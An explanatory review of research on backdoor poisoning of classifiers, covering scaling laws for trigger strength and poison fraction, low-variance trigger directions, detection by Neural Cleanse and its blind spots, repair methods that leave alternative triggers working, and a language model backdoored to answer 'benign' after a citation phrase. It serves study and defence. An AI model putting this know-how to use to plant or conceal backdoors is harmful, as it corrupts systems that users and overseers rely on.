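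Seddik and Seddik assume that the neuron has aligned with the trigger direction, because this keeps the mathematics exact. They checked the assumption by training all the parameters together at π = 0.1. The neuron's overlap with the trigger direction reached 95% of the maximum for a trigger of strength 4 and 64% for one of strength 16. The alignment need not be perfect, because in their approximation the squared term dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is about 32% at π = 0.01 and 10% at π = 0.0001.

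Without poison, training sets β to zero, since the square of the height says nothing about the animal. Poisoned horses lie unusually far from t = 0 and all carry the label "dog", so the square becomes informative. For small π,

β = −π(1 + 2S²)α² / (2(1 + S²))

The poison has created a quadratic trigger detector, whose weight β grows with πα². On a triggered photograph, the squared height is about α², so the detector's effect is proportional to πα⁴, compared with πα² in the linear model. The formula for the success rate is the same, except that πα⁴/(πα⁴ + 4) replaces e/(e + 2). The trigger strength required for a given success rate is therefore proportional to π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be only 3.2 times as strong.

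| Share of horses poisoned, π | Strength for 90% success, fixed features | Strength for 90% success, learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 19 |

These figures are limits for very small π, and the right-hand column somewhat understates the strength the poisoner needs, because squaring magnifies the natural scatter in height. With the exact weights at π = 0.01, strength 6 gives a success rate of about 80%, and reaching 90% takes a strength of nearly 8. The limit is more accurate at π = 0.0001, where strength 19 gives about 89%. The linear figure of 25 is a good approximation even at π = 0.01.

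The boundary is now a parabola that runs almost vertically through the clean data and bends to the right far above and far below it. A squared term is the same for a value and its negative, so the model also responds to downward shifts, which were absent from the training data. At π = 0.01 and strength 8, the model with the exact weights classifies about 91% of horses moved up by 8 as "dog", and about 87% of horses moved down by 8. In an image, moving down would mean darkening the pixels that the trigger brightens.

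Feature learning does not raise the highest attainable success rate. In the small-π limit, both models level off at Φ((1 + S²)/S), which is 98.5% for S = 1.5. With a very strong trigger, training gives triggered horses an average score of −1, the value of their label. But the score still varies with x, with a standard deviation of S/(1 + S²) = 0.46, so the most horse-like 1.5% score above zero. This limit is partly due to the squared loss, which penalises a score of −3 for the label "dog" even though the prediction is correct. A loss without that penalty could let the trigger weight grow further.

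Seddik and Seddik also connect their result with experiments in which a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes. The quarter-power law only partly explains this, because under the law the trigger must still be 3.2 times as strong if the clean data grow a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stays constant.

### How well the law fits image data

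To test the formulas, Seddik and Seddik used the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the class averages and the variation within classes, drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian clusters with the same statistics, and searched for the trigger strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. As the poisoned fraction of the source class rose from 1% to 36%, the required strength scaled as that fraction to the power of about −1/4 in the quadratic model and −1/2 in the linear one, on all three image collections and on purely synthetic data.

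These tests confirm the algebra and show that it holds for a limited sample, but they are weaker evidence about photographs, because the points came from the same distribution that the theory assumes. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained a neural network once with frozen features and once with learned ones. With learned features, a weaker trigger was enough at every poison fraction they tried.

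On MNIST, with π = 0.01 and strength 1, the attack's success rate was 0.97 for the model with a learned feature and 0.15 for the one without. The corresponding rates were 0.95 and 0.07 on Fashion-MNIST, and 0.53 and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. Strength here is in the units of the image data, not in standard deviations, so it isn't comparable with the values in the tables above.

Part of this gap comes from a difference in the two models' clean accuracy, which was 0.97 against 0.85 on MNIST, although the theory predicts the same value for both. The weaker model's attack success rate of 0.15 equals its ordinary error rate, so the trigger had hardly any effect on it. The same is true on CIFAR-10, where the weaker model's success rate was 0.33 and it mislabelled 34% of clean inputs. The learned feature still clearly helped the attack.

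### A stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

So far the trigger has had the same strength in training and at test time. A poisoner often can't arrange this. For example, they can edit training images freely, but they can't make a sticker on a real stop sign as large or as bright as they like. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (May 2026), Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues fixed the trigger strength at test time and varied only the training strength α.

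Their models are linear, with a penalty on large weights, and the data again form two Gaussian clusters. Unlike Seddik and Seddik, they allow the number of dimensions to be comparable with the number of training examples. For the squared loss, they find that the weight the model puts on the trigger direction is close to

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

A, B and C do not depend on the training strength α. A and C grow almost in proportion to the poison fraction, and they are larger when clean data vary little along the trigger. B depends on how clearly the classes differ. The weight rises as Aα/B when α is small and falls as A/(Cα) when α is large. It peaks at α = √(B/C), where it equals A/(2√(BC)). Halving the poison fraction therefore lowers the peak by about 30% and moves it to a strength about 1.4 times as great.

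The decline follows from the fading pull in the one-weight example, because a very large training trigger needs only a tiny weight. That weight is too small for a weaker trigger to work at test time. The same happens with the logistic loss, where the weight shrinks at least as fast as (log α)/α.

This is compatible with the results of Seddik and Seddik. The slope in their linear model has exactly the form of h(α) and peaks at α² = 2/π, or α ≈ 4.5 when π = 0.1. In the table above, it rises to 0.41 and then falls to 0.12. Their success rate keeps rising because the test trigger grows along with the training trigger, which more than makes up for the smaller slope. If the test strength is instead held at 8 in the same model, training strengths of 2, 4.5, 8 and 30 give success rates of 86%, 96%, 90% and 31%. The model trained at strength 30 would label 98% of triggered horses "dog", rather than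 31%, if the test trigger also had strength 30.

The quadratic detector has the same weakness. Its weight β rises at first but eventually falls like 1/α², so feature learning doesn't prevent too strong a training trigger from weakening the attack.

The two papers also define the poison fraction differently. Flynn and colleagues state it as a share of the whole training set, although all the poisoned examples come from one class. Their 5% is therefore the same amount of poison as π = 0.1 in the two-cluster example.

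### Why clean accuracy can rise with trigger strength

Flynn and colleagues also find that a stronger training trigger improves clean accuracy. Weakly triggered images with the wrong label resemble clean images of their original class and interfere with learning the real difference between the classes. Strongly triggered images are easy to separate from the rest, so the model can learn them with little effect on how it classifies clean images. As α grows, the model's weights approach those it would have learned from the clean examples alone.

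With unlimited data, this recovery would hardly show in the accuracy. Let m be the weight that the model puts on the real difference between the classes. If the small contribution of the trigger is left out, clean accuracy is

Φ(m / √(k·m² + ζ))

where k depends on the scatter within the classes and ζ is random noise in the learned weights. The noise grows with the ratio of dimensions to training examples. If ζ is zero, m cancels, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the boundary where it is. With some noise, a larger m helps the real difference stand out. For aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions and about 9,600 training images, the researchers calculate that this noise accounts for nearly 20% of the variance of the scores, while the trigger accounts for less than half a percent.

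This probably explains why clean accuracy rises steadily in their experiments but first dips in the table for π = 0.1. The table assumes unlimited data, so there is no noise that a larger m could help overcome. The data in the table's model also naturally vary as much along the trigger direction as along the content direction, so tilting the boundary lowers clean accuracy.

Flynn and colleagues checked their predictions on ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, using the same two classes. They took aeroplane images amounting to 5% of the training set, relabelled them as cars and added a patch of 2 × 2 pixels in the corner of each. The test trigger had a total size of 0.5, or about 14% of the full brightness range in each colour value of the patch. They varied the training trigger over 20 sizes from 0 to 1.5 and averaged the results over 25 runs. Clean accuracy rose with the size of the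 training trigger, while the attack success rate peaked and then declined. The formulas do not cover deep networks, so they match this experiment only in the shape of the curves.

### The cheapest direction is the one clean data use least

The strength in all these formulas is relative to the natural scatter along the trigger, which had a standard deviation of 1 on the sheet of paper. For a general direction, Seddik and Seddik replace α with αT, where T is the size of a trigger of length 1 measured in standard deviations of the clean data. If the data vary independently along the trigger with standard deviation σ, then T = 1/σ. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, so a poisoner needs less of it in a direction where the clean data vary little. The 25 units needed at π = 0.01 in the linear model become 50 if the standard deviation is 2, and 2.5 if it is 0.1.

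In their text, Seddik and Seddik state the opposite, that a trigger along a direction of large variance is more effective. That does not follow from their own definition of T, and the theoretical work of Flynn and colleagues agrees with the formula. They prove that, for the squared loss, among triggers of equal size, the one along the direction of least variance gets the largest weight. In their ResNet-18 experiments, they used 20 directions with very different variances as triggers, all of size 0.5, and the attack worked best along those with low variance. For their image tests, Seddik and Seddik chose the direction of greatest variance, which is the least effective according to their formula.

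Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) had already reached the same conclusion for a wider range of models in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. They call an attack successful if, as the training data grow, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as a clean model's error. For Gaussian data, they show that the best trigger lies along the direction of least variance and that its size must grow slowly with the number n of training examples, like √(ln n). If clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger of any nonzero size along it succeeds, provided that the poison fraction stays fixed and the model is flexible enough.

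The corner pixel in the 2017 digit experiments is an example of this, because it was dark in every ordinary image. A pixel is rarely constant across real photographs, but many combinations of pixels hardly vary. A trigger along one of those combinations can be too faint for a person to see.

Wang and colleagues also found that a larger trigger always helps the attacker, which is expected because their theory uses the same trigger in training and at test time. In their experiments with a corner patch on CIFAR-10, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased the share of triggered images that the model gave the target label from 87% to 99%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 90% to 93%, which matches the direction that Flynn and colleagues later derived for linear models.

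### Many classes and deep layers

With two classes, there is one boundary and one distance S. A classifier with ten labels has a boundary between every pair of them, and a trigger meant to produce the label "dog" must raise the score for "dog" above the other nine scores. Some of those classes lie close to "dog" and others far away, so the same trigger strength can give very different success rates for different source classes. Neither of the 2026 theories covers classifiers with more than two classes.

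Deep networks are a harder problem. The model of Seddik and Seddik has a single learned feature, which can bend the boundary along only one direction and only into a parabola. A deep network builds features out of other features, and the region where it gives the target label may have a quite different shape. A patch that moves around the image, or a trigger whose effect depends on the content underneath, also isn't a fixed shift in one direction.

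The assumption of bell-shaped clusters has better support, at least for linear models. When Flynn and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian points that had the same averages and covariances, logistic regression produced nearly the same curves for clean accuracy and attack success. There is no such comparison yet for learned features, which can respond to properties of real images, such as edges and textures, that averages and covariances do not capture. The quarter-power law therefore has weaker support in real networks than the preference for low-variance directions, which Flynn and colleagues observed in ResNet-18.

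## What region the trigger opens in a deep network

Each layer of a deep network turns its input into a new list of numbers. The last list contains the image's features, and the final weights use them to compute the scores. In a ResNet-18, a CIFAR-10 photograph starts as 3,072 numbers and ends as 512 features. Many different images produce nearly the same features and so get the same label. Training on the poisoned photographs assigns the label "dog" to a whole region of this feature space rather than storing a copy of the red square. Adding the square to a photograph of a horse is one way to move its features into that region.

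Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, call this the backdoor region. They write the classifier as g(φ(x)), where φ turns the input x into features and g turns features into a label. The backdoor region is part of {z : g(z) = target label}, the set of all features z that get the target label. An alternative trigger is any other change to the input that moves most images into the backdoor region. The definition gives no boundary between the backdoor region and the region where real dogs fall. A changed horse image gets the label "dog" in either region, so a high success rate alone does not show that the change moves images into the backdoor region.

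The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after putting a white patch on 10% of the training images. They subtracted the average features of clean images from those of the same images with the patch to get a direction in feature space. They then shifted the features of 100 clean images along that direction without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the shift that the patch causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. The final weights respond to this shift regardless of which image pattern causes it.

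### One small change that works on every image

In a clean network, the change that turns a horse into a "dog" usually differs from the change that turns a ship into one. With the backdoor, the red square does both. The smallest single change that turns images of every other class into "dog" therefore cannot be larger than the square. A tilted linear boundary has the same effect along one direction. Wang, Yao and colleagues used this size limit in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. They expected the smallest common change to be much larger for labels without a backdoor.

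Their method describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The changed image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

A pixel keeps its colour where m is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where m is 1. For each label t in turn, the method searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

(average of L(f(x′), t) over clean images) + λ·|m|

The first term is small when the changed images get the label t. The second is a weight λ times the sum of all mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The researchers adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still got the label t.

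This gives one mask size per label, and a backdoor should show up as an unusually small one. To judge what is unusual, the method takes the median size and then the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the distances from it. The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the ten sizes are 15, 80, 85, 90, 95, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 125. The median is 100 and the MAD is 15, so the label with size 15 has an index of 3.8. The next smallest, 80, has an index of 0.9.

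In the 2019 tests, all six models with a backdoor had an index above 3, and their six clean counterparts had an index below 2. The researchers created four of the backdoors by training models on data in which 10–20% of the images contained the trigger. The other two came from an attack that modified an already trained face-recognition model and used a trigger designed to excite particular neurons.

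| Model | Size of planted trigger (pixels) | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Altered face model, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Altered face model, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The recovered triggers succeeded at least 97.5% of the time. In the four poisoned models, they appeared in the same place as the planted square, but with some pixels missing or in other colours. In the two altered models, they lay elsewhere in the image and were less than a sixth of the original trigger's size. In all six models, the recovered trigger made the neurons that responded most to the backdoor more than three times as active, on average, as they were on clean images. The recovered triggers therefore had a similar effect inside the network to the original ones, despite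 looking different.

The method also flagged 23 clean labels among the 1,283 in the face recognition model. Wang, Yao and colleagues regard these labels as more vulnerable than the rest, but chance alone could explain the number. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean, which here would be about 29 labels.

### When the smallest mask misses a backdoor

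The method can miss a large trigger because its mask may not be much smaller than those of the ordinary labels. If the smallest mask in the example above had size 60 instead of 15, its index would be 1.8 and the method would not flag it. In the traffic-sign model, detection failed once the planted square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, since small masks were then no longer unusual.

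Faint triggers that cover the whole image cause a similar problem because the method adds up mask values over all pixels. A 3 × 3 patch has a mask of size 9, while a picture blended into a 32 × 32 image at 20% strength has a mask of size 205, even though it may be harder to see. *Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that triggers made to look like natural reflections can therefore go undetected even when the search reconstructs them correctly. With the nearly invisible trigger in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the highest index of the poisoned CIFAR-10 model was 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32.

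Other triggers have no fixed pattern to recover. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) showed in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind miss triggers that change an image's style. Wang, Li and Wong (2026) used a different faint change for every image in *DSA*, and the index stayed below 2 on all three datasets they tested. These networks still have a backdoor region, but no small change shared across images leads into it.

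The search can also succeed on a label without a backdoor. In one CIFAR-10 example in *Pick your Poison*, the recovered "trigger" for the class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane. Pasting an aeroplane onto a picture of a horse gives the network real evidence for that label. The size of the smallest mask is therefore only one piece of evidence in an audit, and a large mask does not rule out a backdoor.

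### Other patterns that produce the target label

If the trigger is only one way into the region, someone who has never seen it should be able to find another. *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) showed that this is possible with access to the trained model and some test images. The researchers first made the classifier less sensitive to noise by adding noise to many copies of an image, cleaning the copies with a second network, and averaging the classifier's decisions on them. Changes that fooled this smoothed classifier contained conspicuous coloured patches, whereas those that fool an ordinary network tend to look like noise. A person then picked out a patch and used it, or a plain square of its colour, as a new trigger for the original classifier.

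The new triggers succeeded more often than the planted ones on all six poisoned classifiers of ImageNet photographs. On one classifier with five classes, the new trigger succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the planted one. In another test, where the planted trigger was black and white, the best new trigger looked quite different from it and succeeded 88.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the planted one. The test sets had only 50 or 200 images, so the smallest gain, about four percentage points, could be due to chance.

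The best control is a small user study in the same paper, in which five people with basic knowledge of machine learning applied the method to a mix of clean and poisoned classifiers. Their triggers succeeded 97% of the time on the poisoned classifiers and 6% on the clean ones, so the weakness came from the poisoning. In four of the six ImageNet classifiers, the researchers had retrained only the final layer of an existing network. Several patterns can therefore activate the same backdoor even when poisoning doesn't change the network's learned features, because a network trained on clean data already maps many different images to similar features.

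Abad and colleagues automated the search and tried it on more kinds of trigger. For each image separately, they looked for a faint change that raised the target label's score and moved the features in the backdoor direction. On the CIFAR-10 network with the white patch, these changes succeeded on 99.8% of images, while the patch itself succeeded on 97.3%. Each colour value could change by at most 32 steps out of 255.

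This is weaker evidence for a shared backdoor region than the user study. A search that optimized only for the target label, without using the backdoor direction, succeeded on 98.2% of images with changes of at most 8 steps. Ordinary networks are also vulnerable to small changes made for a single image, and Abad and colleagues do not report the same search on an otherwise identical clean network. Movement along the backdoor direction is not conclusive either, because that direction overlaps strongly with the final weights for the target label. Almost any change that raises the label's score will therefore move the features along it.

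When their search could stop at any wrong label, it rarely ended at the target label. In a network whose trigger slightly warps the image, it did so for only about 1% of images. For most images, then, the nearest boundary leads to some other class. This seems to conflict with *Neural Cleanse*, but the direction to the nearest boundary differs from image to image, whereas *Neural Cleanse* looks for one change that works on all of them. A backdoor makes the target label easy to reach by a common change without making it the nearest wrong label for each image.

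Backdoors also vary in how far they extend beyond their triggers. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied a language model that had learned to answer "benign" after the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. The researchers expected the same answer after any technical authority followed by a section number. In tests with 42 phrases, the model generalised more narrowly. *Lilith* (2026) notes that researchers still do not know which properties of a network's features let an unseen trigger work.

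### Removing one trigger need not restore the boundary

The obvious repair is to retrain the network on triggered images with their correct labels. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues did this using the triggers they had recovered. After one pass through a small training set, the original trigger's success rate was at most 6.7% in all six models.

Two other experiments in the same paper show why this can be misleading. In the first, the researchers planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target label. One round of recovery and retraining removed only one of them, and it took three rounds to bring all their success rates below 5%. In the second, they switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer of the altered face model with the square trigger, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, so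 a defender who tested only that trigger would have considered the model almost repaired, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

Abad and colleagues found the same pattern with newer repair methods. One, BAN, retrains the network while disturbing its neurons. Another, NAD, trains the network to attend to the same parts of an image as a clean network does. The table gives the range across four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would produce the target label 10% of the time.

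| Repair method | Success of planted trigger afterwards | Success of alternative triggers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| BAN | 8.6–21.1% | 74.2–87.5% |
| NAD | 7.9–10.4% | 63.4–85.0% |

They also retrained networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels and searched again. For three of the four kinds of trigger, new changes of at most 8 steps per colour value still succeeded on 95–99% of CIFAR-10 images.

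Counterexamples containing one pattern move the boundary back in the region that pattern reaches, but may not move it elsewhere. This would explain the results, but so would the ordinary vulnerability of networks to changes tailored to a single image, and there was no matching network trained on clean data for comparison. The pruning experiment does not have this problem because the planted trigger itself survived. In either case, a low success rate for one known trigger does not show that the boundary is back where it would be without the poison.

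### Why sparsely populated places are easy to relabel

Clean examples hold the boundary in place, so a poisoner should meet least resistance where there are few of them. Wang, Li and Wong derive this for an ideal classifier that, at every point, reproduces the share of each label in the training data. Let ρ be the poison fraction of the whole set. At a point x, let p be the density of clean examples, p̃ the density of poisoned ones, and q the share of the clean examples that have the target label. The probability of the target label after poisoning is

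((1 − ρ)·p·q + ρ·p̃) / ((1 − ρ)·p + ρ·p̃)

Let h be the share of clean examples at x that have the most common non-target label. The prediction changes to the target label when the ratio of poisoned to clean examples exceeds h − q. In the invented figures below, "dog" is again the target label.

| Place in feature space | Clean examples there | h | q | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
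| Among the horses | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | over 1,000 |
| Between horses and frogs | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | over 5 |
| Between horses and dogs | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | over 1 |
| Far from every class | 1 | 1 | 0 | over 1 |

Most of the difference comes from the number of clean examples. A place between two classes is also easier to poison because its labels are already mixed, but a place far from every class can be just as easy. The red square helps the attacker because almost no clean photograph contains it. The formula therefore supports a claim about sparse places in general, whether or not they lie between classes.

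A real network usually has no training example at the exact point where it must make a prediction, so it extrapolates from others, and poison in one place can change predictions elsewhere. Wang, Li and Wong tested the effect of sparse clean data by designing triggers that moved images to places with few clean examples. They poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, then retrained the network with a defence that used a small set of clean images. Their trigger still succeeded 79.4% of the time, while none of the six other attacks they tested exceeded 8.6%. This would be expected if clean images cannot correct the network where there are none. But the design also favoured changes that a clean classifier already tended to label as the target class, so the scarcity of clean examples may not be the only reason the trigger survived.

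Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, make the narrower claim that the zones between classes are the easiest to relabel. They describe such a zone as a band of features z that are almost equally far from two class averages, μ₁ and μ₂:

|⟨z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, μ₁ − μ₂⟩| ≤ ε

The expression between the bars is half the difference between the squared distances from z to the two averages. The definition doesn't require the band to be sparse. If all class averages are equally far apart, the average ship lies in the band between horses and dogs. The researchers avoid this problem by using a trigger that moves images to where the bands of all pairs of classes overlap.

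They poisoned 0.01% of the training set, which is five images for CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was above 90% in nearly all their tests and never below 87%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 7.6 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The main results do not include the trigger's success rate on a twin model trained without the poison. That comparison matters because images near several boundaries need only a small change to switch labels, even in a clean model.

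The theory behind the attack explains less than these results suggest. Its proof assumes that each poisoned example independently raises the target label's margin by some average amount. An image that starts at most ε behind then changes label once the poisoned examples have together raised the margin by more than ε. This explains why images near the boundary are easier to relabel. Density matters only in the second half of the proof, where having few clean examples near the boundary means that few change label when it moves. The proof also needs a linear final layer and a loss that curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, which is a strong assumption for a deep network.

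The proof also doesn't explain success with so few examples. It bounds the probability of failure by e^(−k·a²/(8B²)), where B is the most that one example can change the margin. Since a cannot exceed B, the bound for five examples is at least e^(−5/8), or 54%. The strongest guarantee the proof can give is therefore a 46% success rate with five poisoned examples and 71% with ten, whereas the researchers report more than 95% with five to ten.

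Their measurements are more informative about density. They estimated that a relabelled example near the boundary shifts the network's parameters about ten times as far as a comparable one from the middle of a class. The loss cannot easily explain this, because it pulls only about half as hard on an example at the boundary as on one far on the wrong side. A likely reason is that there are few clean examples near the boundary to pull the parameters back.

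### What a two-dimensional picture can and cannot show

Wang, Yao and colleagues illustrate their method with a drawing that has three classes along a line and the trigger as a second axis. This kind of drawing could show the whole two-cluster model, which used only two directions, but for a deep network it either sketches an idea or shows a slice of a much larger space.

One possible slice is the plane that passes through a photograph of a horse, the same photograph with the red square, and a photograph of a dog. Each point on the plane is an image, coloured by the label the network gives it. The colours show where the line from the plain horse to the triggered one enters the region labelled "dog", and comparing the same slice in the clean twin shows whether the poison caused this.

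The slice is much less reliable for distances, because it contains only two of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. If the boundary near an image is roughly flat, it typically looks about 39 times as far away in a randomly chosen plane as it really is (the square root of 3,072/2). A plane that contains the trigger is biased differently, because it includes the short route to "dog" but usually leaves out nearer boundaries with other classes, such as those Abad and colleagues found when they accepted any wrong label. Such a plane also cannot show how far the "dog" region extends in other directions, or whether two separate patches of it join outside the plane.

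Flat pictures are also misleading about noise. Abad and colleagues assume that most small disturbances change neither the label of a clean image nor that of a triggered one, even though the trigger is itself a small disturbance. They note that this would be impossible in a low-dimensional space but is not unusual in a high-dimensional one. A random step as long as the trigger typically covers about 71% of that length along the trigger's direction, forwards or backwards, in two dimensions, but only about 1.8% in 3,072 dimensions. An image can therefore keep its label under almost all random noise of a given size, even though one particular step of that size would change it to the target label.

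Cluster plots such as those of Liu and colleagues reduce all the features to two coordinates, so images with quite different features, and different predictions, can land on the same spot. A line drawn between two clusters is therefore not the network's decision boundary.

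## How many poisoned examples it takes, and which models resist

Feng and colleagues poisoned only five images, but their trigger moved images close to many boundaries at once. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested similarly small amounts of poison with patterns they had not fitted to any network. They added a fixed pattern to between 1 and 5,000 training images of one class in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (60,000 training images each), and to between 1 and 1,000 in CIFAR-10. The images kept their correct labels, so each one changed the trigger's weight only slightly.

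### One to three examples leave a trace

An association this weak may not change any predictions, so the researchers measured probabilities instead. Let f(x) be the probability that the network gives to the target label on test image x, and let x′ be the same image with the pattern. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

f(x′) − f(x) > 1/(number of classes)

With ten classes, the threshold is 0.1. If the pattern raises the probability of "dog" on a horse photograph from 0.02 to 0.15, the photograph counts towards the score, although the network may still be 80% sure that it shows a horse. A rise from 0.47 to 0.52 does not count, although it can change the label. A higher score is therefore evidence that the network has learned something about the pattern, but not that the pattern reliably produces the target label.

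Networks learned strong random noise over the whole image more easily than the other patterns. The noise pattern's score rose significantly between zero and three poisoned examples in all six combinations of three datasets and two target classes. One to three examples among 50,000 or more can thus have a measurable effect.

Causing errors took more poisoned examples. When Yang and colleagues added the patterns to test images from other classes, the strongest noise lowered accuracy even in networks trained without poison, so only the drop beyond that counts as an effect of the training data. This further drop began at around 10 to 100 poisoned examples, or about 0.02–0.2% of the training set. It is not an attack success rate, because a wrong label need not be the target label. Clean accuracy stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% for all the CIFAR-10 networks.

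The noise patterns generally had higher scores than small patterns in a corner, and Yang and colleagues suggest that networks learn dispersed patterns more easily. But the noise patterns also changed the images more. On CIFAR-10, they changed an average image by 7.7 to 23.2 units of Euclidean distance, compared with 4.3 for the largest corner pattern. Across the seven patterns, the correlation between the size of this change and the average score was 0.98 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on MNIST and 0.84 on Fashion-MNIST. Trigger strength could therefore explain most of the difference in scores, and the experiment does not show that spreading out a pattern of fixed strength makes it easier to learn.

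Small numbers of examples also affected networks trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers used NICO++, a collection that labels both the object in a photograph and its setting, such as autumn or water. They removed every training photograph with a given setting, put back a few that all showed the same kind of object, and fine-tuned a pretrained network on the result. In five of nine trials, ten such photographs, less than 0.02% of the training set, significantly affected how often the network gave that object's label to other objects in the same setting.

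### Why weight decay and noise help

Yang and colleagues tried three changes to training. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random noise added to the input images both lowered the spurious score and raised accuracy on images with the pattern. At well-chosen strengths, they had little effect on clean accuracy. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient at each training step, did not help without lowering clean accuracy. None of the three removed the association completely.

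The paper's linear model with squared loss explains the first two results. Suppose that a pattern of strength s appears on a small share p of the whole training set, always with the correct label. Clean data vary along the pattern with variance σ², and the penalty on large weights has strength λ. Solving the model's equations for very small p gives the amount by which the pattern raises the target label's score:

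rise ≈ p · r · s²/(σ² + λ)

Here r is the part of the label's value that, on average, the image content does not explain. If clean images hardly vary along the pattern and the penalty is weak, the fraction on the right is very large, so a tiny p is enough. Adding noise to the images increases σ², which affects the denominator in the same way as a stronger penalty. Either change also reduces the weight on the image content, which increases r and cancels part of the benefit.

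Gradient clipping probably fails because correctly labelled examples with a pattern rarely produce large gradients in the first place.

The researchers also tried two methods for removing the influence of the patterned examples after training, and neither was effective. Using a smaller network was not a reliable remedy either, because larger networks did not always learn the patterns more easily.

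### The backdoor learning curve

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measure a classifier's susceptibility by introducing the poison gradually. They keep all the poisoned examples in the training set but multiply their loss by a weight u between 0 and 1. For each u, training minimises

L(clean data; θ) + u · L(poisoned data; θ) + λΩ(θ)

where θ denotes the parameters and Ω is a penalty on large ones. At u = 0 the poison has no influence, and at u = 1 it has its full influence. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images, with the target label counted as correct, against u. A curve that drops steeply near zero belongs to a classifier that learns the trigger from very little pressure.

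The backdoor learning slope summarises the start of the curve. To keep it between −1 and 1, the researchers define it as

slope = −(2/π) · arctan(dL/du at u = 0)

A slope near 0 means a little poison hardly changes the loss on triggered images, while a slope near 1 means the loss drops very fast. For simple classifiers, an engineer can calculate the slope without training on the poison. The calculation combines how strongly the poisoned examples pull on each parameter with how strongly the clean data and the penalty resist. This shows how far the parameters would move, and therefore how much the loss would change.

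The slope measures only the initial response, and the arctangent maps all steep responses to values just below 1. In the earlier one-weight example with a penalty, the slope is 0.99 when the trigger works, but still 0.70 when it fails. The dividing line is at 0.92.

This limits its usefulness for deep networks. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, both pretrained on ImageNet, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They added a faint pattern to each poisoned image as the trigger and gave the image the label of the next class in the list. The poison fractions in the table are shares of the whole training set.

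| Network | Poison fraction | Epochs | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 42% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 72% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 53% | 97% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 81% | 99% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 88% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 94% | 98% |

At 5% poison, the larger network had a much higher success rate, and longer training raised the rate for both networks. At 15%, the difference between the networks shrank to six percentage points. For ResNet-18 after ten epochs, the estimated slope was 0.9955 at both poison fractions, although the success rates were 42% and 88%. Across all runs, the slope estimated from a small change in u ranged only from 0.9955 to 0.9992.

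ResNet-50 recognised ordinary images slightly better, which may explain part of its advantage, along with its larger size. Better recognition helps when the target label depends on the original class, so the advantage might have been smaller with a single target label.

### Settings that block the trigger

For simpler classifiers, Cinà and colleagues found settings that gave high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate. They trained on pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, with 1,500 images per pair and 10% of the training set poisoned. The clearest case was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which classifies an image by its similarity to training images. One parameter sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and slow fading produces a smooth, almost straight boundary. With slow fading and a strong penalty, the classifier could still separate the two classes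 but was too inflexible to also learn the trigger.

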